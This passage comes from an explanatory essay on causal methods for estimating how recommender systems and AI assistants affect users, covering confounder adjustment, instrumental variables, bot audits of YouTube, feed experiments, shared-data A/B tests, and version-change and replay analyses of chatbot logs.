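Adjustment usually helped. Double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in more than half of the comparisons, but its estimate still differed significantly from the experiment's in about three quarters of them. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models, because Facebook had not kept the details of each auction. The methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. They did worse when a larger share of the group saw the advert, which left fewer people for comparison.

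The contrast with the earlier study is partly due to the size of the effects. Eckles and Bakshy's best model underestimated how often people would share a link unprompted by about 9 percent, which turned a ratio of 6.8 into 7.4. The same error would make an advert that raises purchases by 5 percent seem to raise them by 15 percent. Many recommendation effects are closer in size to the advert's. In the Latin American shopping experiment, for example, recommendations raised page views by 5 to 9 percent. An adjustment good enough to show that friends strongly affect which links people share may be useless for measuring the effect of a change to a feed.

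### Estimating hidden traits from the log

If taste affects many exposures at once, the pattern of exposures carries information about it. In *The Deconfounded Recommender*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018) use this pattern to build a substitute for unrecorded confounders. They imagine a film fan who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because there are only two. But she had few chances to see any and liked both that she saw, so they may be stronger evidence of her taste than their number suggests.

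Their method first fits a factor model to the record of who watched what. This describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers, and gives an expected exposure â for every pair. It then models user u's rating of a film i that they have watched as

rating = θᵤ·βᵢ + γᵤâᵤᵢ + noise

Here θᵤ describes the user's preferences, βᵢ describes the film's attributes, and γᵤ measures how strongly this user's ratings depend on the substitute. The method's theory assumes that no hidden confounder affects exposure to only one item, that the factor model is right, and that the number of items grows without limit.

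Wang and colleagues tested it on two data sets in which people had rated both randomly selected items and items they had chosen. The models learned from the ratings of chosen items and predicted the ratings of random ones. Adding the substitute to a standard model reduced the mean squared error from 1.96 to 1.77 for songs on Yahoo and from 1.42 to 1.34 for coats. It did not always help, and for new users rating coats the error rose from 1.49 to 1.54. This is a fair test of how well a model predicts what people would think of an item they had not chosen. It doesn't measure influence, because it leaves out what they would have done without the item. Also, an "exposure" in these data is an item the user chose to rate, whether or not a system had shown it to them.

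### Counterexamples

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) showed that we can learn about the hidden trait and still not know its effect on behaviour. Suppose a log records exposure to three kinds of content, and each exposure equals the user's taste plus separate random variation, where taste and each random variation have variance 1. A factor model can correctly infer that a single taste affects all three exposures. If the variables are normally distributed, the following worlds still produce identical data. In each, behaviour has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with every exposure.

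| Effect of one unit of each exposure | Effect of one unit of taste | Variance of the noise in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| −0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |

Adding more kinds of content doesn't solve this, because it reduces the uncertainty about each exposure's effect but not about the effect of a policy that changes the whole feed. With 99 kinds, the data are consistent both with exposure having no effect and with each exposure having an effect of 0.01. Raising all 99 exposures by one unit would change behaviour by 0 in the first case and by 0.99 in the second.

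An analyst interested in a single exposure may not need the factor model. In the world where exposure does nothing, an ordinary regression on all 99 exposures estimates an effect of 0.01 for each, close to the true value of zero. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) argues for the simpler method. Wang and colleagues reply to D'Amour that their recommender deals with one item at a time and rests on different assumptions.

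If a user's taste can be recovered exactly from their exposures, a different problem arises, because two users with different tastes never have the same exposures. The log then has no record of how a football fan responds to a cooking fan's feed. D'Amour proved that in this case, without assumptions about the form of the relationship, the effect of the whole set of exposures is identified only if there was no confounding to begin with.

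Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) challenged the idea of the substitute confounder itself in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. One of their examples has two exposures, which could be two clips. Half of users see each clip, independently of whether they see the other. The users who would search for recipes anyway happen to be those who saw exactly one clip. A factor model finds nothing to adjust for, since the exposures are independent. Yet together they perfectly predict who will search, although neither has any effect. The example is contrived, but it shows that a variable can explain the association between exposures without explaining their association with behaviour.

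Yixin Wang and David Blei, who developed the general method, later proposed two further assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues agree that these are enough to control confounding, but say that they make some of the original theorems fail, because the substitute becomes a fixed function of the exposures and an analyst can't hold it constant while changing the exposures. In an earlier reply to the same critics, also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei maintained that the foundations were intact and listed some limits, including that they don't recommend the method when the causes affect one another, as in a time series. This seems to exclude most recommender logs, because watching one clip changes which clips come next.

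### Proxies for taste

D'Amour suggests looking for proxies, recorded variables that reflect the hidden trait. Suppose that, in the two worlds with the same log, the analyst also has two separate measures of taste, P and Q, such as a survey answer and a list of magazine subscriptions. Each equals taste plus its own noise, and neither has any other connection to exposure or behaviour. If Y = bX + cU + noise, then the covariance of Y with X is 2b + c, and its covariance with Q is b + c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves b, the effect of exposure. This correctly gives 1 − 1 = 0 in the similarity world and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the influence world. P sets the scale, since its covariance with Q shows how much of Q's variation comes from taste.

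Good proxies are hard to find, because much of what a platform records about users' tastes also goes into its ranker or results from it. *Multiple Causes* (2019) suggests using some exposures as proxies when estimating the effects of others. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) combines a proxy with the pattern of exposures, so the proxy can be less informative. Both approaches still require the analyst to know which arrows are absent from the causal graph.

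### Poisson Influence Factorization

Sridhar, De Bacco and Blei (2022), in *Estimating Social Influence from Observational Data*, apply substitutes to influence between friends. In their example, Isabela buys a sports drink and her friend Judy buys the same one the next day. Their method, Poisson Influence Factorization (PIF), infers people's traits from the friendship network and items' attributes from the first day's purchases. It then models the expected number of units of item k that person i buys on the second day as

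λᵢₖ = γₖ·cᵢ + αᵢ·wₖ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼₖβⱼ

The first term covers the person's inferred traits, cᵢ, and the second covers the item's inferred attributes, wₖ. In the third, aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are friends, xⱼₖ is 1 if j bought the item on the first day, and βⱼ is j's influence.

PIF can only find traits that affect several friendships or purchases. If two friends share a liking for a single song, perhaps because they attended the same concert, a factor model has no pattern to detect, and Sridhar and colleagues stress that no data can test whether such likings exist. They take no side in the dispute over Wang and Blei's theory, but to argue that the substitutes capture the hidden traits, they rely on the same inference from independence among the recorded variables that Ogburn and colleagues reject.

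They tested PIF on a real social network with simulated purchases. When confounding from people's traits and items' attributes was strongest, PIF's best version reduced the mean squared error by 88 percent compared with no adjustment, while a version that used the true traits reduced it by 95 percent. The test favoured PIF because the simulated purchases came from the same kind of model that PIF fits. In another test, 30 percent of friends shared a random liking for about 1,000 items, and accuracy fell sharply only when these likings were twice as strong as people's other preferences.

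When nobody in the simulation influenced anybody, PIF's estimates still showed a little influence. Their typical error was about 0.011, compared with 0.049 without adjustment. The model doesn't allow negative influence, so when the true influence is zero, every error is an overestimate, and averaging over more people won't cancel it.

Sridhar and colleagues also applied PIF to about 4,000 users of Last.fm. Their estimate of average influence fell from 0.004 to 0.0006 after adjustment. This reduction was somewhat larger than the fivefold one that Sharma and Cosley found on the same site by matching friends with strangers. With a rival factor model, the estimate was 0.0003. The two models predicted which songs people would play later almost equally well (0.67 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5), so predictive accuracy gives little reason to prefer either estimate.

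## Random and accidental variation in recommendations

An analyst can avoid measuring and adjusting for taste by using only variation in exposure that is unrelated to it. Economists call the source of that variation an instrument. It must change exposure, share no cause with behaviour, and affect behaviour only through exposure.

The exploration flag Z meets all three conditions in the running example. When both mechanisms are at work, so that Y = 0.5X + U + noise, exposure has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 2 with behaviour. A regression therefore gives an effect of 1, twice the true one. The covariance of the flag and behaviour is

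cov(Z, Y) = 0.5 cov(Z, X) + cov(Z, U) + cov(Z, noise)

The last two terms are zero because the system drew Z at random. Dividing by cov(Z, X), which is 1, gives the true effect of 0.5. The same ratio also gives the true effect in the other two worlds.

| | Regression | cov(Z, Y) / cov(Z, X) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity world | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence world | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both mechanisms | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

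This approach makes the estimate less precise. With both mechanisms at work, about 200 users are enough for a standard error of 0.1. If the flag contributes only a tenth as much to exposure, the same precision requires about 20,000 users. Platforms have a reason to keep the random variation small, because random recommendations are usually worse than the ranker's.

### The condition that comes from design

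An analyst can check in the log that the flag changes exposure, and randomisation ensures that the flag shares no cause with behaviour. But whether the flag affects behaviour only through exposure depends on how the app works, and FCI could not determine this when both mechanisms were present.

If notifications sent with the random picks prompt searches, the ratio wrongly includes the notifications' effect in the estimated effect of the clips. The error is larger when the flag has less effect on exposure. For example, if the true effect of exposure is 0.5, and one unit of the flag raises exposure by 0.1 and also directly raises behaviour by 0.05, the estimate is (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.05) / 0.1 = 1, twice the true effect.

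*On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 1995) describes how drug trials use random assignment to keep patients' health from determining who gets the drug, and a placebo to keep the assignment itself from affecting them. The nearest equivalent for an app is to change only what fills a recommendation slot.

Pearl also showed that any three normally distributed variables fit a model in which Z is a valid instrument, as long as Z and X are correlated. The ratio therefore always gives an answer, even if that answer has nothing to do with how the data arose. He conjectured that, without further assumptions, no data on a continuous exposure could contradict such a model. Gunsilius (2018) proved this in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, but the proof needs very irregular relationships, in which exposure jumps erratically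 as the flag changes. If the relationships are assumed to be continuous, some invalid instruments can be detected in principle.

When exposure is yes or no, data can reveal a very bad instrument without that assumption. If the flag affects searching only through the clip, a user who would miss the clip under either setting would search under both settings or neither. So no user would both miss the clip and not search with the flag off, and miss the clip and search with it on. The share of users who would do the first plus the share who would do the second therefore cannot exceed 100 percent.

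Suppose 10 percent of users see the clip with the flag off and 20 percent see it with the flag on. With the flag off, 5 percent of those who miss the clip search. If notifications raise that rate to 30 percent with the flag on, then 85.5 percent of users neither see the clip nor search when the flag is off, and 24 percent search without seeing it when the flag is on. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the flag fails the test. If notifications raise the rate only to 15 percent, the total is 97.5 percent and the flag passes, even though notifications have tripled the search rate among users who miss the clip.

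### Surges of traffic on Amazon

Outside researchers seldom have logs that flag randomized recommendations, so they look for accidental variation that serves the same purpose. Sharma and colleagues (2015) used sudden surges of visitors to Amazon product pages, which expose many more people than usual to the recommendations there. If a surge is unrelated to demand for the recommended products, the recommender caused the extra clicks on those recommendations.

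The data came from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft browser toolbar and agreed to share their browsing. Between September 2013 and May 2014 they made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products on Amazon. The site's web addresses contain a code for how the visitor arrived, which let the researchers separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from a search.

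To count as a surge, a day's traffic had to be at least five times the product's median, five times the previous day's and five times the average of the previous week, with at least ten different visitors. The researchers found 4,774 surges affecting 4,126 products. They then required that direct visits to the recommended products stay fairly steady, to exclude cases like George Saunders's television appearance.

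Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. On the day of a surge, it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, or 3 per 100. At that rate, the recommendations cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and at least 9 come from people who would have found the product anyway. These figures are invented, but they match the study's causal click rate of about 3 percent and illustrate the calculation behind its estimate that at least 75 percent of clicks would have happened anyway.

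The requirement that direct visits to a recommended product stay "steady" was loose. They could vary by up to 30 percent of the size of the surge, which in this example is 150 visits, ten times the number of extra clicks. Direct visits could also stay flat even though demand had risen, because people the broadcast made curious about Saunders's older books might click the link on the page instead of searching. Both problems would make recommendations look more effective than they are, so the 75 percent figure still holds as a minimum. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because a stricter steadiness rule favours recommended products that few people want to visit at all. With no steadiness rule, the causal click rate was about 4 percent.

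The estimate applies to products that had surges and to the visitors who took part in them. These products were more popular than average and included a disproportionate number of ebooks. The visitors were somewhat more likely than usual to have a strong interest in the product's category. Excluding the holiday season did not significantly change the estimate. The study covered only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for every visitor, so the estimate could be different for a personalised feed.

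Each estimate also covered only one page at a time. If Amazon removed every recommendation, shoppers would probably search more, so the effect of the whole system should be smaller than the sum of these estimates. Sharma and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of all recommendation traffic were causal, the recommender would account for about 8 percent of page views. That is close to the result of the Latin American shopping experiment, but the two sites are different and the agreement may be partly luck.

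Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) followed up on the same logs in *Split-door criterion*, replacing the search for surges with an independence test. They looked for 15-day periods in which visits to a product were independent of direct visits to the item recommended beside it. They argued that the two products share no source of demand during such periods, so every click on the recommendation is causal. More than 7,000 of about 114,000 candidate periods passed the test. The causal click rate was 2.6 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for a simple count of clicks.

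This resembles constraint-based discovery and needs a form of faithfulness. It also assumes that anything that makes people click on a recommendation also makes some people visit the product directly, which rules out the gap in the Saunders case. Fifteen days is very little data for showing that two series are unrelated, so the researchers set a strict threshold. When they relaxed it, over 20,000 periods passed, but they estimated that about one in five was invalid.

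### Bots that copy real viewers

Researchers outside a company can also create variation themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built automated accounts that imitated real people and then stopped imitating them. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right channels, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen tracks.

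For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four bots. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The others followed YouTube's recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. With repeats, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos each.

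The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bots that followed the person. The researchers scored each channel's partisanship on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, where far-right content starts at 0.16. In a regression that controlled for what the person had watched before, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video in the first phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003.

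Earlier research on logs had found that a run of partisan videos predicts more of them later, but the order of events could not show whether the viewers' interests had changed or the recommender had responded too strongly. The design also helps to separate these explanations. Bots with the same run in their history went on to watch videos that were less partisan than those people watched, which suggests that the viewers' interests had changed.

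In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the viewing habits of a moderate person. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after the bots watched about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. They note that their results apply only to desktop viewing on YouTube after its 2019 changes, and that the bots did months of viewing in two or three days.

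The comparison is between what a person watched and what a bot would watch if it only followed recommendations, so it does not show what the person would have watched without the recommender. Suppose someone watches ten videos. They find five by searching, all far-right, and five through recommendations, three of them far-right. Their viewing is 80 percent far-right, while the bot's would be 60 percent. The recommender therefore looks moderating, yet it supplied three of the eight far-right videos, and nobody knows what the person would have watched in their place. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the bots copied.

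Bots also have no opinions to change, but *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments on people. Participants watched or skipped a first video, then chose each later one themselves, as real viewers do, from four options. The experimenters randomly gave them either a slanted system, in which three of the four options mostly shared the politics of the last video, or a balanced one, with two from each side. A session lasted at most five videos, so the small effects on participants' attitudes are weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

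### Randomising a real feed

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X studied a feed that people already used, so it is the most direct recent evidence of how a deployed algorithm affects its users. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because users could choose between its two feeds themselves in 2023.

About 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Comparing people by the feed they actually used would bring back confounding, since those who switched back may differ from those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues therefore used the assignment as an instrument for the feed used. If 85 percent in each group complied and the rest used the other feed, assignment changed the feed of about 70 percent of people. Dividing the 0.12 standard deviation shift in political views by 0.7 would give an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations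 for those people.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2 percent of those moved to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. The algorithmic feed showed fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11 percent compared with 27 percent) and more from political activists (27 percent compared with 22 percent).

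The evidence that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm comes from their chronological feeds, which show only posts from accounts they follow. At the end of the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in this feed was 9 percentage points higher for participants who had been using the algorithmic feed than for those who had not. But only a minority of participants supplied this data.

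The contrast between switching on and switching off is weaker evidence than either result alone. The researchers randomised which feed people moved to, but people had chosen their starting feed. Only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants started on the chronological feed, and they were older and better educated on average. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the contrast, but the groups could still differ in ways nobody recorded, such as a desire for control.

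*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) was a larger experiment that tested five new ranking algorithms instead of an existing one. Four of them were designed to reduce polarization. The experiment recruited 9,386 adult social media users between July and October 2024, and found significant effects on three of ten outcomes specified in advance. Polarization fell, and positive experiences on the platform and active time also changed. So a feed can affect polarization, even though X's algorithm had no detectable effect on it.

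### Effects that spread between users

These experiments compare two groups of people, and the comparison is biased if what happens to one group affects the other. Someone on the algorithmic feed might repost an activist's message to a friend on the chronological one. If the friend's views then shift too, the difference between the groups understates the algorithm's effect. When a few thousand participants are scattered across a country, few are likely to know each other, but the experiment then doesn't measure any effect they had on everyone else.

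In the running example, suppose each user has one friend, and behaviour also depends on the friend's exposure:

Y = 0.5X + 0.3 × (friend's X) + U + noise

If the system draws a separate flag for each user, a user's own flag is unrelated to the friend's exposure, so the ratio still gives 0.5, which is the right answer for a change to one user's feed. But raising everyone's exposure by one unit would raise behaviour by 0.8. If the log records who is friends with whom, the analyst can recover the remaining 0.3 by using the friend's flag as a second instrument. When the connections are unknown or run through offline conversations, a common solution is to randomise whole groups, such as cities or countries, and accept a less precise estimate.

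### Test arms that share a model

Users can also affect one another without contact when both arms of a test train on the same data, as in the earlier A/B test of viewing history. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies a test on a large commercial recommender in which the new algorithm promoted recently published content. The platform assigned entire countries to the new algorithm or the old one, but both algorithms learned from the same pool of data.

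Recent content also gained ground in countries that kept the old algorithm, and it gained most where people's viewing had overlapped most with that of the treated countries. This is probably because treated users revealed which new items were worth watching, and the old algorithm then recommended those items too. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation across countries and not rigorous proof. If they are right, the new algorithm caused part of the gain in the countries that kept the old one.

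Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that sharing data can even make the worse algorithm win. Suppose users click on clip A 10 percent of the time and on clip B 20 percent of the time, but B happened to get few clicks early on and looks worse. A greedy ranker always shows whichever clip looks better, so on its own it shows A forever and gets a click rate of 10 percent. A second ranker does the same except that it picks at random a tenth of the time. It soon has enough data to rank B higher, and its click rate becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 19.5 percent. If the two rankers share data, the greedy one also switches to B and gets 20 percent.

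In an A/B test with shared data, the greedy ranker learns about B from the other ranker's random picks without making any itself. It gets 20 percent and wins by half a percentage point. If the company then gives the greedy ranker to everyone, and another clip does poorly at first by chance, there are no random picks left to correct the ranker's mistake. Li and colleagues show that the test favors the worse algorithm when that algorithm explores too little, but still favors the better one when the worse algorithm explores too much.

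One proposed check fits the way companies already introduce new algorithms, which is to gradually increase the share of users who get them. If overall results deteriorate as the apparent winner gets more users, it was probably benefiting from data produced by the losing algorithm's exploration.

Training each algorithm only on its own users' data, as Merkov and colleagues recommend, puts the algorithm with fewer users at a disadvantage. Splitting the catalogue as well, so that each group sees only its own items, separates the algorithms further but leaves each with fewer items to recommend. This removed the most bias in one set of simulations by Brennan and colleagues. Randomising clusters of similar users removed the least, though it did not create a new bias in the opposite direction. A company can also switch all users back and forth between the two algorithms, but after a switch, users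 may still buy items that the previous algorithm recommended.

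## Attributing changes in users to AI assistants

A platform can change what people see by changing its recommender. It has less control over what an AI assistant writes to them, because users choose the assistant, write the prompts and decide how to answer each reply. The assistant's tenth reply depends on its previous nine and on the user's messages, so users partly determine what they are exposed to.

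Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment in which people discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to be uncivil, then answer questions about democratic institutions. One participant, a 40-year-old therapist, soon steers the chatbot towards politeness. Another, a 22-year-old internet troll, insults it, and the exchange gets steadily worse. Both were randomly assigned to the same condition, but they had very different conversations, and the traits that shaped those conversations may also affect their views of democracy.

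Suppose an experiment randomly assigns participants to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. Half of the participants are combative and half are calm, and 30 percent of the combative ones and 70 percent of the calm ones trust elections, whichever chatbot they get. With the uncivil chatbot, 80 percent of combative participants and 20 percent of calm ones end up in a hostile conversation. Of those who had a hostile conversation, 80 percent are combative, so 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 percent trust elections. Among those whose conversation stayed polite, 62 percent do. Hostility seems to reduce trust by 24 points, although it has no effect, because this comparison doesn't use the randomisation. Comparing everyone who got the uncivil chatbot with everyone who got the civil one would give the right answer, zero.

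### What an experimenter can assign

Fresh and Shin separate several effects that researchers tend to treat as one. An assistant's policy is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply. It includes the model, its hidden instructions and its settings.

| Cause | Question | Can researchers randomise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What if people got this assistant instead of that one? | Yes |
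| Opening message | Does it matter how the assistant begins? | Yes, if the assistant writes first |
| One later reply | What if the assistant had answered differently here? | Yes, at the points where they step in |
| Whole conversation | What if this person had had that conversation? | No, because the person writes half of it |
| A feature, such as hostility | What does a more hostile conversation do? | Only indirectly, by changing the policy or a reply |

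The effect of a policy is the easiest to estimate and usually the one a company or regulator needs. It is an average over all the conversations the policy leads to, however different they are. The policy must stay the same throughout the study. This condition fails if the company updates the model partway through, or if the assistant learns from earlier participants which arguments work.

Estimating a policy's effect doesn't identify which part of the policy caused it. Instructions to be civil may also make a chatbot seem more expert and keep people talking longer. Random assignment to the civil chatbot is a doubtful instrument for civility because it probably affects attitudes in other ways too.

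A researcher can study a single reply by letting a conversation run to a certain point and then choosing the next message at random. This measures the effect of that message at the points where the researcher steps in. The same words can still mean different things to different people. Sympathy, for example, may seem sincere after a friendly exchange and patronising after several dismissive answers.

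An analyst with only a log could compare conversations that were identical up to some point and then received different replies. Fresh and Shin doubt that this removes confounding, because the text may not capture beliefs or moods that affect both the next message and the outcome. That seems too pessimistic for an assistant that receives only text, because a user's mood can then affect the reply only through the text. A log of everything the model received would therefore control for confounding as well as a full record of a ranker's inputs would. It would have to include the hidden instructions and any stored memories of the user, which a public data set is unlikely to contain.

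Overlap is a harder problem because nearly every conversation is unique after a few turns, so there is rarely another user with the same history who got a different reply. Analysts can group histories by a summary, such as how civil the conversation has been, but anything the summary leaves out can confound the comparison again. The study of delusional conversations had this problem because it reduced each message to a yes-or-no label.

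### Version changes on WildChat

Companies replace their models on dates that individual users don't choose. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used these changes to look for effects on users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free ChatGPT site. They suspected a feedback loop in which models learn opinions from users and repeat them, and users take the repetition as independent support. In their mathematical model of 100 users and one assistant, the group becomes certain of something false if the users and the assistant each give the other's stated beliefs more than a tenth of full weight.

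If such a loop exists, users' ideas should become less varied, and a new version trained on more recent human data should speed up the decline. The data covered 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these came from software using the site as a free service.

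They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering algorithm to arrange the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broad groups near the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their measure, lineage diversity, can be written as

D = 1 − log E[ |T| / |T(u, v)| ] / log |T|

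Here |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |T(u, v)| is the number in the smallest group that contains both u and v, two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. E is the average over all such pairs. D ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when every pair has only the root in common. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if the smallest group shared by each pair contains 1,000 concepts.

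The formula averages a ratio that can be very large, so a few repeated concepts have a large effect. If 999 pairs in 1,000 are unrelated and one pair is identical, the average is about 1,000 and D is again 0.5, even though this second set of messages is far more varied than the first by ordinary standards.

### Looking for a bend

To find out whether a new version changed the trend, Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design. In its simplest form, it fits diversity on day t as

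D(t) = a + b(t − t₀) + c × max(0, t − t₀) + noise

where t₀ is the day the site switched versions, b is the slope before the switch, and c is the change in slope afterwards. If c is negative, diversity began to fall faster or rise more slowly on that day. The design assumes that confounders change smoothly. Other influences on diversity may rise or fall around the switch, but their trends must not bend on the same day.

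With their data, Qiu and colleagues could run this test for three switches. On the main measure, the slope turned downward at all three, and each change was statistically significant. They also tried five other combinations of measure and data. They consider the evidence strong for GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 but ambiguous for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125. For that version, four of the six results were not significant, and one of those four, based on how evenly concepts were spread across topics, pointed towards more diversity (p = 0.06).

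The trends over the year were also mixed. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, while diversity across all concepts fell in both groups.

### Who was asking, and about what

The site's total can bend even if no individual user has changed. Suppose D is 0.5 in a tree of a million concepts, and a new version attracts people who all want help with the same political essay. If they gradually come to supply 5 percent of the concepts, D falls to 0.41, even though none of the earlier users has changed what they ask. The filter for repeated openings would miss these newcomers if they worded their requests differently. A change in the mix of users also accounted for most of the shift on Bing Copilot.

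WildChat's users chose to visit a free site and agreed to let it publish their conversations, and a new model could easily change who does so. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias.

To deal with this, they ran a second analysis on the most active 1 percent of users (roughly 1,700 people). They compared each user with themselves over time to test whether diversity was lower after more version changes, controlling for the date, the language, the user's stage of activity on the site and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were significant, and neither of those used the main measure, for which p was 0.07. The other three had p-values of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.98. The six negative signs are weaker support than six independent results would be, because they all come from the same people's conversations. The analysis also tests for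 a slightly different effect. A count of past version changes picks up a lasting drop in diversity after each switch, while the kink design looks for a change in slope.

If the data identify users correctly, newcomers can't produce a change within a user. But WildChat has no accounts, so a school or office that shares an internet address may look like one very active user. The people using that address could change while the data still show a single user, and such addresses are especially likely to be in the top 1 percent of users by activity.

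Following individual users also doesn't rule out outside events as a cause. The "0613" in GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 stands for 13 June, near the end of the school year in many countries. If the site switched to that model soon afterwards, the trend could have changed slope because students stopped asking about set texts. Users could also have moved tasks between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 when one of them improved, changing the mix of questions each received. Qiu and colleagues considered the possibility that people left for other companies' models, but those models came out on different dates.

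Even if the switch did affect users, that wouldn't establish the feedback loop. A new version may answer political questions more cautiously or process long documents better, and people may change what they ask as a result. That would be an effect of the assistant's policy, but it wouldn't depend on the model having learned from users.

Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence. They say they have not eliminated every confounder and are not certain why diversity dropped. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, and that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter chatbots' replies. A company could also give each new version to a random half of its users a few weeks early, so that school holidays and elections would affect both halves equally.

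### Replaying the model

With an assistant, unlike most other influences on people, researchers can save a prompt and later find out what a different model would have written in reply. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses this to estimate how well each of several models would do if everybody used it.

Suppose a news app lets readers choose between two models that summarise articles. Half of the readers are demanding and like 50 percent of short summaries and 40 percent of long ones. The rest are easy-going and like 90 percent of short summaries and 80 percent of long ones. Model A writes a short summary 90 percent of the time, and model B does so 20 percent of the time. Readers would like 69 percent of the summaries if everybody used A, and 62 percent if everybody used B. But 80 percent of demanding readers choose A, and 80 percent of easy-going readers choose B.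 The log therefore shows that readers liked 57 percent of A's summaries and 74 percent of B's, which makes B seem much better than A although it is worse.

Now suppose the app assigns a model at random to a small group of readers and asks them to rate the results. Demanding readers are no longer more likely to get short summaries, so the ratings show that readers in general like 70 percent of short summaries and 60 percent of long ones. Replaying both models on saved articles shows how often each writes short ones. Combining the two gives 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69 percent for A and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62 percent for B. In general,

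value of model a in context x = Σₘ P(m | x, a) r(x, m)

where P(m | x, a) is how often the replayed model a produces output m in context x, and r(x, m) is the average rating of that output in the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this identifies the value of each model without any use of the log. The log can only make the estimate more precise, for instance by showing which kinds of output tend to get similar ratings.

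Comparing the groups' average ratings would also identify the values for models in the experiment. Replay helps because each rating then provides information about every model that might have produced a similar output. The same reasoning should extend to a model that nobody in the experiment used, if its outputs resemble ones that people rated, but the theorem covers only models in the experiment.

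The result depends on several assumptions. The experiment must assign models at random, and its prompts must be typical of those the analyst cares about. The replayed model must behave as it would in real use, and the experiment must include the kinds of output that model produces. People must react to a given output as they would outside the experiment. The choice of model may affect the rating only through the output, which fails if readers see a famous company's name and rate its summaries higher because of it. Given the prompt and the model, the output must not depend on anything hidden about the user.

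That last assumption is reasonable for a single reply, because the prompt is the model's only information about the person. It fails in a longer conversation, where the user's hidden traits affect their later messages and, through them, the assistant's later replies. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore restrict their result to single-round use.

Suppose half of users are patient and half are impatient. Patient users are satisfied 80 percent of the time and impatient users 40 percent, whatever answer they get. Model A asks a question before it answers. Patient users reply in detail and get a full answer, while impatient users type one word and get a vague answer. Model B immediately gives everyone a full answer. An experiment assigns users to the models at random, and satisfaction is 60 percent with each.

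| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfaction according to the formula | 53% | 67% |

The formula gives the wrong result because full answers went to all of B's users but only to A's patient ones. Across the experiment, two thirds of the people who got a full answer were patient, so full answers have a satisfaction rate of 67 percent and vague ones 40 percent. The formula attributes this difference to the answers. Comparing the two groups directly still gives the right result, because it doesn't use data on which conversation each person had.

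Replay also becomes harder after the first turn, because a saved conversation contains the user's responses to what the old model wrote. If the new model writes something else, researchers have to guess how the user would have responded, and using a simulated user would introduce further assumptions.

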